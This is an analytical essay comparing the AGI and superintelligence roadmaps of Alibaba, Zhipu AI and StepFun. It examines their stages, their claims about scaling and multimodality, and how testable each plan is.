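Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said that achieving it now appeared inevitable. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025) gives the Chinese wording as 确定性事件, an event that is certain to happen, which is if anything firmer. As evidence, Wu said that in the previous three years AI had gone from high-school to PhD level and won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are mostly examination results, so his claim of inevitability reflected his confidence more than the evidence.

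Wu said the goal of AGI was to free people from 80% of routine work. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (zhangxinyue, 2025), a same-day report for the business site TMTPost, described this as automating as much as 80% of existing jobs, which is a much bigger claim. Wu was more interested in ASI, which he said could produce "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" to work on medicine, new materials, energy, the climate and interstellar travel.

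### The three stages

In the first stage, which Wu called the emergence of intelligence, AI learns from humans. The internet made this possible by digitizing nearly all human knowledge. Models trained on that text learned to hold a conversation, work out what a person wants, answer questions and reason over several steps. Wu described this as the main theme of recent years.

In September 2025, Wu placed the industry in the second stage, autonomous action, in which AI assists humans. A person sets the goal, and the system breaks it into steps, uses and creates tools, and acts in the digital and physical worlds. Models had already learned to use tools, but Wu said agents still mostly handled short, standardized tasks and would have to get better at writing software to handle longer ones. He said an agent that could code on its own could in theory solve infinitely complex problems, as a team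 of engineers would. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI.

The claim about infinite complexity is too strong. Code helps when someone can state a problem precisely and check the solution. Even a perfect programmer can't know what customers will want next year or make a clinical trial finish sooner.

In the third stage, self-iteration, AI surpasses humans. Wu expected the second stage to help make this possible, because agents and robots might outnumber people and would connect AI to most of the world's activity and data. He named two conditions for the third stage.

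### Raw data and self-learning

Wu observed that AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and programming. People created the knowledge in these fields and expressed it in text, so a model can train on the original. For most other subjects, especially the physical world, a model has only people's summaries. Wu's first condition was therefore direct access to raw data.

Wu gave the example of the head of a car company who plans next year's product using rounds of user surveys and internal discussions about which features to add or keep. An AI that gets the same surveys has only second-hand information. If it had all the underlying data from the vehicles, Wu said, it could design a far better car than human teams could through countless discussions. He compared this to self-driving software, where developers stopped writing rules and let the system learn from sensor data.

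The example is only partly convincing. Vehicle data would show which features drivers use and which parts fail, both of which surveys capture poorly. But it can't show how buyers would react to a feature that no car has yet, or what they would pay for it. Someone would have to build the feature and test it, so the AI would need to run experiments as well as read data. Wu did add that AI must continuously interact with the world.

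Self-driving is also a weaker precedent than it looks because, under Wu's own roadmap, it still counts as learning from humans. Wu had used the example in his 2024 keynote, where he said that the models had learned from vast amounts of human driving and now drove better than most drivers (Alibaba Cloud, 2024).

Wu's other condition was self-learning, in which he combined two different abilities. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data pipelines and upgrade their architectures, which AI researchers do now. They would also learn from use. Each interaction would act as fine-tuning, and each round of feedback would adjust their parameters. Yang had hoped to avoid this kind of continual learning, which changes the parameters, by using a very long context. A model could become a good AI researcher without learning from use, since it could design a better successor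 whose parameters also stay fixed.

Wu expected many such cycles to produce an early form of ASI. After that "singularity", he said, technological progress would accelerate beyond imagination.

### What the roadmap implies about scaling

Wu argued for building infrastructure because he expected people to use many AI agents. He said each person might have dozens or hundreds of them working around the clock, perhaps using the equivalent of 100 graphics chips per person. He called tokens the electricity of the future and said only five or six "super AI clouds" worldwide might be able to supply them. He said Alibaba would carry out its three-year, 380-billion-yuan investment plan and then add to it.

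Most of that computing power would go into running models rather than training them. Demand for it could grow even if models stopped improving, as long as people kept finding uses for existing ones. So Wu's case for building data centres doesn't depend on a scaling law.

It is also hard to reconcile with his own figures. To justify the long-term plan, he said that token consumption was doubling every two to three months, which is 16-fold to 64-fold growth in a year. Yet he expected the energy consumption of Alibaba Cloud's data centres to grow only tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. Either more efficient chips and models will make up almost all of the difference, or the doubling will soon end.

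The third stage is hard to reconcile with the sufficiency claim. Even a model that predicted text perfectly would have no readings from the car, and a larger one would still lack continual learning. In 2024, before he added requirements for such data and for continual learning, Wu was closer to believing that scale alone was enough. He said that true AGI would require a larger and more general system of knowledge and more complex reasoning, and that staying competitive would cost billions or even tens of billions of US dollars.

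However, he described them as problems to be solved largely through adoption, not as research problems that might defeat Alibaba. As customers put AI to work, it would gain their data and feedback, and models would learn to improve themselves. This view suits Alibaba's commercial interests, since it sells the platform to which customers would connect their data. Adoption could well supply the raw data, but it won't settle the scientific question of whether a model can keep changing its parameters without losing what it already knows.

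### No dates, tests or controls

Wu gave no date for AGI or ASI. He gave long-range timeframes only for energy use in 2032 and for global AI investment, which he expected to exceed US$4 trillion over five years.

Wu also named no score or task that would mark the move from learning from humans to assisting them, or from assisting them to surpassing them. The 80% of routine work comes closest to a threshold, but he didn't say whose work he meant or how to count it. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) calls the result a concrete roadmap. It is concrete about spending, but it includes no measure of AI progress that could show Alibaba had fallen behind schedule.

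Towards the end, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he said. He predicted that every household and factory would have countless agents and robots, and that ten hours of work might yield ten or a hundred times as much as before. He didn't discuss what could go wrong or who would control a system cleverer than its operators.

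Wu wanted models that change with every interaction. Developers test a model before they release it, and the results apply to the parameters it had at the time. If the parameters keep changing, somebody has to keep testing the model or limit what it can change. Wu mentioned neither, which is a serious omission.

### The Wuzhen speech

On 7 November 2025, Wu presented the roadmap again at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a state-backed event. In the transcript published in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), he called the second stage "the transition toward" AGI and said that "we are now at its very beginning". Above the transcript, the reporter paraphrases Wu differently, as saying that the industry was entering a stage in which AGI was "no longer just a concept but a present reality".

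| | Hangzhou, September 2025 | Wuzhen, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from humans | Emergence of intelligence | Emergence of intelligence |
| Assisting humans | Autonomous action | Transition toward AGI |
| Surpassing humans | Self-iteration | Realization of ASI |
| Where the industry stood | In the second stage | At the very beginning of the second stage |
| Distance to ASI | The path was becoming clearer | Far in the future |

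Wu had changed two labels but kept the stages, and he gave no new definition of AGI. He said agents could do many digital tasks and operate certain devices, but those abilities would not meet the definition he had given in September. The edited English transcript may have lost some nuance, but an editor is unlikely to have turned "AGI is here" into "the transition toward AGI".

He was more cautious than in Hangzhou, possibly because of the audience. He began with the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, said its 2035 goal was within reach, and spent much of the speech on what AI could do for old people, children and people with disabilities. An executive addressing officials would be expected to do all this. But his prediction that superintelligence was far off did nothing for Alibaba's share price, which makes it a little more credible.

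### Belief or the share price

Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, took the September keynote as a sign that Chinese technology companies were beginning to talk differently. She argued that China's technologists constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it, which she called a "faith gap". After Jack Ma criticized China's financial regulation in 2020, the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was called off within days. A wider crackdown followed, and large companies learned not to describe grand futures. Wang thought that DeepSeek's success had changed the mood, and that Wu, a co-founder who rarely spoke in public, was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to preach superintelligence seriously.

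Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, republished Afra Wang's column with a more sceptical preface. He thought Wu had seemed sincere, but that the best explanation for Alibaba's new story was probably the jump in its share price, driven by the growth of its cloud business and its renewed promise to spend. Investors around the world were rewarding companies that stood to gain if AI succeeded, so Alibaba's leaders had good reason to tell it.

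Alibaba's Hong Kong shares were up 6.3% by late morning, according to zhangxinyue, and KrASIA reports that they rose more than 9% during the day to their highest level since October 2021. On the same day, Alibaba also promised to spend more than it had planned, released its largest model yet, Qwen3-Max, announced a partnership with Nvidia and said it would open data centres in several more countries. Any of these announcements could have moved the shares, which might have risen as much if Wu had not mentioned superintelligence. The rise reflects what investors liked that day, so it is only indirect evidence of why Wu said what he did.

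Wu's 2024 keynote is a better test because he had much the same things to sell a year earlier. According to Alibaba Cloud, he said that the world was in the early stages of "the AGI transformation" and that AI would take over the digital world and transform the physical one. He also said that AI accounted for over half of new demand for computing power, and that Alibaba Cloud couldn't keep up with its customers. AGI was therefore already part of the sales pitch in 2024, and Wu's 2025 speech was less of a break with past silence on AGI than Wang suggests. More than a third of the 2025 transcript is about operating systems, cloud platforms and Alibaba's products, although Wang wrote that he devoted the entire speech to superintelligence.

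The 2025 speech added the three stages, the certainty about AGI and the goal of superintelligence. Alibaba wanted to sell cloud services just as much the year before, so that motive can't explain these additions by itself. Schneider's point about investors explains them better, because by late 2025 investors were paying very high prices for anything connected with AI. Wang's explanation also fits the timing, since DeepSeek's breakthrough came between the two speeches.

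Cloud customers don't need the third stage. *阿里雲劍指2026* (陳, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud aimed to win 80% of the growth in China's AI cloud market in 2026, and that 70% of business customers who used large models through its service also bought computing power. Reliable agents would bring in those orders, and the prospect of superintelligence adds little. Alibaba seems to have agreed, since its English account of the event, *Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference 2025* (Alibaba Group, 2025), covers models, networks, customers and spending but never mentions AGI or ASI.

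If the third stage was a pitch, it was more likely aimed at investors, who value companies partly on distant profits, and at researchers choosing an employer. The English account counts slightly against the investor explanation, because it appeared on the group's corporate website, where a company would normally repeat a story meant to raise its share price.

The state is a less likely target. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted by Afra Wang, notes that the AI+ plan doesn't cite AGI as the driver of the changes it calls for and pays little attention to frontier AI. Wu therefore didn't take his goal from the plan, and he kept both AGI and ASI in the Wuzhen speech.

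The keynote is good evidence that Wu had become willing to talk about superintelligence in public, but weak evidence that he believed in it, because many people who mattered to Alibaba would have been pleased to hear him talk about it. None of this shows that he was insincere.

### What Alibaba's leaders said in 2026

Soon after the Spring Festival of 2026, Wu visited a private school in Hangzhou that Alibaba funds, along with Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman Joe Tsai and other executives. According to 世界新聞網's *馬雲：AI讓教育降低死記硬背 孩子更多時間學藝術和運動*, Ma told the teachers that AI was arriving fast and that nobody had prepared enough for it. Wu told the same audience, which had no reason to buy computing power, that curiosity, empathy and physical strength would distinguish people from machines. He added that sport would become more and more important once AI had replaced mental labour.

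Wu's advice to the teachers is better evidence of what he believes than the keynote is. The advice wasn't private, since the school published an account of the visit, but it would be an odd way to attract investors. It suggests that he expects AI to take over most mental work within the lifetime of today's pupils, which is close to expecting AGI.

He gave investors revenue forecasts with the company's spring results, according to Crystal Liu of Alibaba's news site Alizila. He forecast that annual recurring revenue from models and AI applications would pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and reach 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. He also said AI products would bring in more than conventional cloud computing in about a year.

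Wu spoke about "machine intelligence" at the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026. He estimated that machines now did less than 3% as much thinking as people and predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. According to 联合早报's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026), he based this prediction on an analogy with physical work, saying that machines already do 99.9% of it and that he expected them to do the same share of the thinking. He denied that machine intelligence was a substitute for human intelligence and said it would leave people more time for creative work.

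Going from 3% to 1,000 times is about a 33,000-fold increase, or roughly 15 doublings. At the pace Wu had claimed for token consumption in 2025, that would take two and a half to four years. He gave no date, and it's unclear how anyone would measure an amount of thinking, so the forecast is no easier to check than the three stages.

By 2026, Alibaba was citing superintelligence as a reason to build larger models. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports that the company plans a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion in its flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max. Wu said the larger model would handle "more complex, longer-horizon tasks" as the company pursued ASI. Alibaba kept this goal even as the Qwen team's public representative changed. Lin Junyang led the team at the time of the 2025 keynote, but JawaPos' *Alibaba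 Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026) reports that Liu Dayiheng, who heads Qwen's language-model project at a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, presented the plans in 2026.

Alibaba evidently still expects larger models to perform better. Increasing the parameter count from 2.4 trillion to 10 trillion would lower loss by only about 0.009, according to a rough extrapolation from the Chinchilla constants that treats every parameter as active.

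Wu's other route to superintelligence was recursive self-improvement, in which a model repeatedly helps to improve itself. According to 李 (2026), the model finds its weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, builds training data and evaluates the results. Alibaba (2026) says that Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 such cycles in a month of fully automated runs. The updated model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 40 to 45. Other post-training methods also contributed, so the rise doesn't show how much the model gained from improving itself.

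Alibaba said that in another experiment the model worked on part of a chip for more than 60 hours, made over 10,000 calls to chip-design software and reduced the part's area by 42% with no loss of performance.

If these results hold up, models have begun to do some of the research work that Wu assigned to the third stage. But a computer can check most results in programming and chip design, and Wu said in 2025 that AI was already advancing fastest in such fields. The 33 cycles also ended in a new version of the model rather than a model that learns from each interaction. Continual learning and raw data from the physical world remain open problems.

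Wu didn't claim that a bigger model would solve these problems. According to 李's account, he said a sufficiently clever brain was not enough, because AI also had to understand sounds, images, facial expressions and movement, and fit human culture, taste and values.

Tsai was more practical. He told the same conference that AI was moving from technical breakthroughs to creating value at scale in real settings, according to IT之家's *阿里吴泳铭：全力投入 AI 基础设施建设* (2026). Alibaba's shares rose 5.1% that day, but the company had also unveiled a new AI chip, so the market reaction is as hard to interpret as it was in 2025.

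Wu's firmest long-range commitment was again about infrastructure. He said Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide would exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. A year earlier he had promised that their energy consumption would increase tenfold between 2022 and 2032, but he didn't give the 2022 figure, so it isn't possible to tell from the two speeches whether the plan had grown.

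## The staged plans of Zhipu AI and StepFun

Eddie Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence but gave no test for when a stage has ended. Zhipu AI has published a five-level plan and placed its own models on it, so outsiders can check at least part of the plan. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, also has a three-stage plan. It depends on building one model that both understands and generates visual content, which is still an open technical problem.

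### Zhipu's scheme before the ladder

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, dates the plan to 2019, the year the company began. Tang (2024), in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, presented it in English slides as a combination of memory, reasoning and "unconscious" learning. He also used the psychologists' distinction between System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking).

His undated Chinese slides, *Super intelligence*, describe more of the scheme. In their diagram, very large pre-training gives the model a memory of facts, while other components reason, detect errors, make "conscious" decisions and reflect on user feedback. The components work together rather than forming stages, but they cover most of the later staged plan. The slides mention ChatGLM, which Zhipu released in 2023, so they can't show how much of the plan existed in 2019.

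### Three versions of the five levels

Zhang Fan, Zhipu's chief operating officer, listed five levels of AI at a technology conference in December 2024. According to QbitAI (2024), he thought Zhipu was already doing very well at the first level, language, and that models like OpenAI's o1 were beginning to reach the second, solving complex problems. The third level is tool use, in which an agent operates a phone, a computer or even a car through its screen, as a person would. At the fourth level, AI would teach itself. At the fifth, it would surpass humans and investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

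The lowest three levels match those of OpenAI's scale, which runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to organizations. Zhang cited that scale in 2025, and TechNode's *BEYOND Expo 2025* (2025) reports that Zhipu's plans followed it.

Zhipu then published a different list in its prospectus of 30 December 2025, and Tang presented a similar one at a gathering of researchers in Beijing 11 days later.

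| Level | Zhang Fan, December 2024 | Prospectus, 30 December 2025 | Tang Jie, 10 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | Pre-training | Memorizing knowledge |
| 2 | Solving complex problems | Alignment and reasoning | Reasoning |
| 3 | Using tools | Self-learning | Reflection and self-learning |
| 4 | Self-learning | Self-perception | Self-awareness |
| 5 | Surpassing humans | Consciousness | Perhaps consciousness |

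The prospectus concedes that the industry has no official standard for AGI and then describes what marks each level:

- **Pre-training.** Machines learn to "understand, write and speak human languages".
- **Alignment and reasoning.** They learn to follow human intentions, to reason and to plan, and to handle images, sound, video and actions as well as text.
- **Self-learning.** They learn "from what they thought and did" by criticizing and reflecting on it.
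- **Self-perception.** Without human supervision, they "develop their own attitudes and emotions" by watching and interpreting their own behaviour.
- **Consciousness.** They become "aware of their internal and external existence", much as people are.

The wording of the fourth level resembles the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people often work out what they feel by noticing what they do. Tang described the level more modestly, saying in ChinaTalk's translation that a self-aware model could explain why it had produced something, what it is and what its goals are. He acknowledged that experts disagree about whether large models can reach this level and called himself "somewhat supportive" of the idea that they can. His only claim about consciousness was that AI might have it one day.

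The biggest change between 2024 and 2026 is in the top level of the ladder, which went from surpassing humans in science to being conscious. Scientists could check a machine's discoveries, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, so the ladder became harder to test shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The difference may be due more to who was speaking than to a change of plan. Zhang's job was to sell models to businesses, which care about tool use, and Tang had been using the vocabulary of consciousness in his slides for some time.

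In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, chief executive Zhang Peng defines AGI as a system that does as well as an average person across tasks. A system could meet that definition without emotions or awareness of any kind. The prospectus includes both on the path to AGI, so Zhipu's leaders don't agree on what counts as AGI.

### Where Zhipu places its models

In its prospectus, Zhipu claims to have models at the first three of its five levels. It places GLM-130B, a model from 2022, at pre-training, the chatbot model ChatGLM at alignment and reasoning, and AutoGLM Rumination, an agent from March 2025, at self-learning. It says it is advancing towards the last two levels.

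The claim about self-learning is the weakest of these. AutoGLM Rumination can spend tens of minutes on an open-ended question, searching for information, checking what it has found and changing course, which fits the prospectus's loose definition. But an agent can correct a mistake during a task without learning from it. If its parameters stay the same after it abandons a useless line of search, it may well make the same mistake when the next user asks a similar question.

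Tang's remarks suggest that Zhipu has not completed the self-learning level. At the January gathering he said that current models were still not good enough at memory and continual learning. Six months later he made "fully self-training" one of Zhipu's research priorities. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* explains this as having AI systems create new knowledge by playing against one another. Zhipu would have less need to set this goal if it had already reached the self-learning level in any strong sense.

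### Whether anyone could test the levels

It would be fairly easy to tell whether a model had reached the lowest stages of Zhipu's plan. Researchers have many tests of language and reasoning, and Zhipu would only have to name the score a model must reach.

Self-learning is testable too, with more effort. A tester could have a model work at an unfamiliar company for a month, then give new tasks there to both that model and an identical copy that had never worked there. If the experienced model did better, and no developer had retrained it in the meantime, it must have learned something.

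Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, raised the same problem at the January gathering. He asked what a self-learning model would have to do to convince people. It might run a profitable trading system or solve a scientific problem that no one else could. He also pointed out that people use the term for different things, such as a chatbot adapting to one user, a coding agent learning one company's software, or a future system mastering organic chemistry from scratch, as a doctoral student does. Each would need its own measure. Yao thought that weak forms of self-learning already existed and would improve gradually. If he is right, models will reach level three gradually, not on a particular date.

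Tang's version of self-awareness is partly testable. Testers can add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the model mentions the hint when explaining its answer. Mechanistic interpretability could provide a stricter check by comparing the explanation with the computations inside the model. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that Tang has made interpretability a major direction of Zhipu's research, but for safety rather than to measure progress through the plan's stages.

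The prospectus's version, which includes attitudes and emotions, is much harder to test. A model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, so its statements are poor evidence. The same difficulty applies to consciousness. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that machine consciousness is a philosophical question because people have no agreed definition or test for it. A company could write its own definition and then meet it. For example, it might call a robot self-aware if it recognized itself in a mirror, and then program it to recognize its own casing. The letter warns that such definitions will lead to premature announcements and hype.

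*A Definition of AGI* defines the goal in a more measurable way. It takes the abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard, divides them into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The resulting profile can show that a model reasons well but remembers badly, and no area has to come before another. One weakness is that psychologists designed the tests for people. A person who does well on a short memory test can usually remember things at work, but a model that does well may not.

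### The comparison with a growing child

Tang justifies the order of the levels by comparing models with people. He says that children first memorize what they read in books, then learn to reason, do mathematics and think abstractly, and that large models have developed in the same order. To work out what comes next, he looks at what people can still do far better than models, namely combine the senses, remember and continue to learn, and reflect on themselves.

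This is a reasonable way to find out what models lack, but it doesn't predict well the order in which they will acquire it. Children's abilities appear in a certain order partly because their brains and bodies grow and partly because schools teach easy things first. Neither reason applies to machines, and models have already departed from the human order. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told the same gathering that vision models could make out very fine details but failed to tell left from right, which children learn early.

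Children don't go through Zhipu's stages in order either. A baby sees, hears and feels long before it knows a word, and most toddlers recognize themselves in a mirror years before they can read. Zhipu puts consciousness last, but if babies are conscious, as most people believe, it comes near the beginning of human development.

Tang offered a second account of progress that doesn't depend on the ladder. He said computers can represent and process information, write programs and search. They can store more than people, follow more complicated logic and search faster. A system that combined these strengths might become superintelligent in some areas. This account doesn't require a machine to have emotions or be aware of itself, so the top two levels could be unnecessary. In *Super intelligence*, Tang compared models with the evolution of the brain but added that he was no expert on the subject.

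### The ladder after the listing

In 2026 Zhipu began to describe its progress in more practical terms. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under the company's registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, still gives "enabling machines to think like humans" as its sole objective. But the outlook for the year sets out a new sequence of stages, none of which involves emotions or consciousness. "Vibe coding", in which a person asks for code in ordinary language, gives way to "agentic engineering", in which AI plans, tests and revises software. Next come digital engineers that can improve themselves, followed by agents that can complete long tasks coherently.

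Tang launched a research plan called "Touch High" in an internal letter in July 2026. Besides self-training, its priorities are long tasks, autonomous agents and safety controls that keep pace with the models' abilities. According to The Standard, Tang wants the agents to become "digital employees" that debate, cooperate, review code and allocate resources among themselves. He also gave a much shorter path to AGI, saying that AI was moving from perception (sight and hearing) to cognition (understanding and reasoning) and that AGI would come next.

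Tang may not have given up the upper levels, since everything in the letter would fit at or below self-learning. But Zhipu's priorities concern the part of the ladder that researchers can work on and measure, which makes the plan more believable than the prospectus. Long tasks and self-training will certainly need computing power, but the plan assumes that they also need new methods, since Zhipu would not list them separately if it expected a larger pre-training run to produce them.

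### Simulating, exploring and summarizing the world

Jiang Daxin bases the order of StepFun's stages on how a model gets its knowledge. The model first simulates the world, then explores it, and finally summarizes it.

A model learns to simulate the world from existing recordings. StepFun's technical path starts with models for a single medium, such as text, speech or images, and then moves to multimodal models. It then unifies understanding and generation, so that the same model can interpret a picture and draw one. The model explores the world through reinforcement learning. Summarizing the world means using AI for science to find general laws behind what the model has observed.

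Gravity illustrates the three stages. A model that simulates the world, trained on thousands of videos of falling objects, can predict what a dropped cup will do. A model that explores drops things to see what happens. A model that summarizes works out the law that governs all falling objects.

Jiang's order is easier to defend than Zhipu's because each stage provides something the next one uses. A model that can already predict roughly what its actions will do needs fewer attempts to learn a task, and scientists need observations before they can infer laws. But the stages don't have to come in this order. DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason by reinforcement learning without being able to generate images, and a program can search a table of measurements for laws without having observed the events measured.

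#### The blackboard

Jiang explains why understanding and generation belong in one model with the example of a video of someone writing on a blackboard. The model has to generate what comes next.

Suppose the board shows "17 + 25 =" and the teacher is raising the chalk again. The model has to read the sum, work out that the answer is 42, and draw a naturally moving hand writing it in realistic chalk marks. A model that could only generate might produce a realistic video of the teacher writing 36, while one that could only understand could work out the answer but not show the teacher writing it.

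The example shows that good video prediction needs both abilities, but not that the same model must have them. One model could read the board and pass the instruction "the teacher writes 42" to another that draws it, because the important information fits into a sentence. This works less well for a cup about to slide off a tray, where the outcome depends on angles, friction and the movement of a hand, and a written description would lose most of that information. A physical example like this would support Jiang's conclusion better than the blackboard does.

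#### Why the next frame is harder than the next token

Language models owe much of their success to one simple exercise, predicting the next token. The obvious equivalent for video is to predict the next frame. Jiang's explanation of why this is so much harder starts from the size of the problem. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about one million dimensions, meaning one million values that the model has to get right:

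1024 × 1024 = 1,048,576

With separate values for red, green and blue, the number rises to about 3.1 million.

A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens. It can give every one of them a probability, and the training software can raise the probability of the token that really came next. No such list is possible for frames. Even if each pixel could take only 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images would be

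256^1,048,576 ≈ 10^2,525,000

which is a number with about 2.5 million digits.

A developer could instead have the model predict a brightness for each pixel and penalize it by the square of the error. This causes another problem when the future is uncertain. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to write a 1 or a 7, and a certain pixel will be white (1) in one case and black (0) in the other. If the model predicts the value p, its average penalty is

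½(1 − p)² + ½p²

This is lowest at p = ½, so the model does best by drawing the pixel grey. Over the whole image it draws a blurred mixture of both digits, which the teacher will certainly not write. A language model in the same position would give each digit a probability of 50% and then pick one.

The penalty also doesn't depend on meaning. A digit 60 pixels wide and 80 pixels high covers 4,800 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. A model that reproduced the wall, the light and the teacher's jacket perfectly but wrote the wrong answer would get an excellent score. In text, the answer is its own token, so a mistake brings a large penalty.

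Developers have ways around these difficulties. Diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into one plausible image, so they don't have to average all the possibilities. Another method cuts the image into patches and represents each as a token from a fixed list. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image becomes 4,096 tokens. But one second of video at 24 frames would take 98,304 tokens, about as many as a novel.

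One million is also a somewhat misleading figure. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, and so are successive frames, which is why video files can be compressed so heavily. Far fewer than a million things can really change from one frame to the next, and the main difficulty is getting a model to learn the few that matter.

More computing power has worked well for text because developers already had a suitable task to train models on. If video still lacks an equally good task, StepFun has to find one before a larger model will help much, and Jiang's belief in scaling can't mean that more computing power is enough by itself.

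### The disagreement over multimodality

StepFun holds that AGI requires multimodality. According to an account of an investor meeting in 2026, DeepSeek treats multimodality as one component of AGI.

StepFun argues that much of what people know about the world, such as how hard to grip an egg, never gets written down. An agent that is to drive a car or work in a kitchen has to understand space and movement, and video contains far more about both than text does. Video would also help with the shortage of good text that worries Yang Zhilin. In *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (zhangxinyue, 2025), Jiang says that models combining different forms of intelligence, such as visual and spatial intelligence, will ultimately lead to AGI.

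Jiang's belief that multimodality is essential suits StepFun's business, so he would have good reason to state it even if he had doubts. By May 2025 the company had released 22 models in several media, and its partners included the carmaker Geely, the phone maker OPPO and a robotics firm. Jiang presented this range as what set StepFun apart from its competitors.

Liang Wenfeng's earlier interviews contain the best argument for DeepSeek's position. If human thinking is a process in language, as he conjectured in 2023, then sight only supplies material for it. Computers can also check a model's answers much more easily in mathematics and code than in video. On this argument, a laboratory that is short of chips should use most of them for reasoning and add vision later. In 2024, Zhang Fan of Zhipu similarly described text models as the brain, multimodal models as the eyes and agents as the hands.

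But multimodality was also one of Liang's three bets in 2024, so the two firms may disagree more about how soon to work on vision and how many chips to give it than about whether AGI needs it.

Alibaba's experience gives DeepSeek's view some support. Lin told the January gathering that language models often became "dumber" when developers taught them to see. His team had only recently avoided this, with a vision model that roughly equalled its 235-billion-parameter language model. He didn't expect vision to make the model much more intelligent, and was satisfied that it no longer made the model worse. If learning from images greatly improved general reasoning, some of the benefit should have appeared by then.

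StepFun could reply that this tested the wrong kind of model, because a language model with vision added later may never learn what a model trained on video from the start would. The confusion of left and right supports this, since it shows that skill with language doesn't automatically bring an understanding of space. A fair comparison would be to train two models with the same computing power, one on text alone and the other on text and video, and test both on problems that involve no images. If the video model reasoned better, DeepSeek would have a reason to change its priorities.

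Part of the dispute depends on the definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* includes perception among its ten areas, so a model without sight or hearing couldn't get full marks however well it reasoned. A firm that wants an AI mathematician or programmer can do without much of that perceptual ability. People born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, so sight isn't necessary for general intelligence, but they still learn about the world through touch, hearing and movement, all of which a model trained only on text lacks.

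Tang's position is between the two. He made "sensory integration", the combination of sight, sound and other inputs, a priority for 2026 because he thought AI would need it to carry out long tasks on phones and computers and eventually to enter the physical world. On this view, a model needs multimodality to do such work, whether or not it improves the model's reasoning.

### StepFun's sequence in practice

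By May 2025, StepFun was working on several of its stages at once. Jiang told zhangxinyue's publication that the path to AGI was clearer than ever and that the company was working in three directions. It was adding reinforcement learning to pre-trained models to improve their reasoning, trying to unify understanding and generation in vision, and developing agents for cars, humanoid robots and other devices.

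Reinforcement learning had therefore moved ahead of its place in the sequence. Jiang planned to release a reasoning model called Step R1 within two or three months, but was still hoping for a breakthrough in unified vision. Prioritizing reinforcement learning was a sensible response to the success of DeepSeek's R1 four months earlier. AI for science, the final part of the sequence, was not among the three directions.

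Jiang still considered unification crucial to building a "world model", which can predict how its surroundings will change. He also had a commercial reason for putting agents into devices. He said that an agent needs to know what is going on around its user, and that phones and smart glasses can collect that information. The devices would bring StepFun both customers and data.

In 2026 StepFun's device business, with its millions of phones and cars, became the most visible part of the plan. This is consistent with a belief that AI has to perceive the physical world, and StepFun later extended the idea to a phone of its own. The business is weaker evidence of whether Jiang still expects unified understanding and generation to come before AGI, because carmakers and phone makers want an assistant that works now and would buy the same one from a firm with no plan for AGI.

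## What the researchers tell one another

Founders can be vague about the engineering when they talk to customers or investors. This is harder with other specialists, who know which results are hard to get and can often run the experiment themselves. On 10 January 2026, Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin and Lin Junyang, senior people from three of the five firms, spoke to specialists at AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing organized by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. DeepSeek's researchers stayed away because they were finishing a new model, according to ChinaTalk.

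The meeting was a less frank setting than a private conversation between colleagues. A transcript soon circulated online, Zhipu had listed two days earlier, and the panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, was one of the investors who interviewed Yang in 2024. Even so, the speakers said several things that an investor relations adviser would have advised against.

### Scaling the known and the unknown

Tang said that Zhipu would probably keep scaling in 2026, but he distinguished between scaling the known, which means adding data to a method that already works to find its limit, and scaling the unknown, which means looking for undiscovered paradigms. He wanted new architectures for very long contexts, better ways to compress knowledge, and models with memory and continual learning.

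The phrase "scaling the unknown" is odd, because nobody can scale up a method they don't have, but Tang did distinguish it from the known path and explained why that path wouldn't be enough.

Tang's reason was cost. He told the panel that training data had grown from 10 to 30 terabytes and might reach 100 (he probably meant trillions of tokens). He expected more data to keep bringing gains, but said a company might spend one or two billion and gain very little. The corrected Chinchilla constants support this, since going from 30 to 100 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by less than 0.01 and more than triples the cost of training a model of the same size. Tang also thought that pushing reinforcement learning harder still brought small gains.

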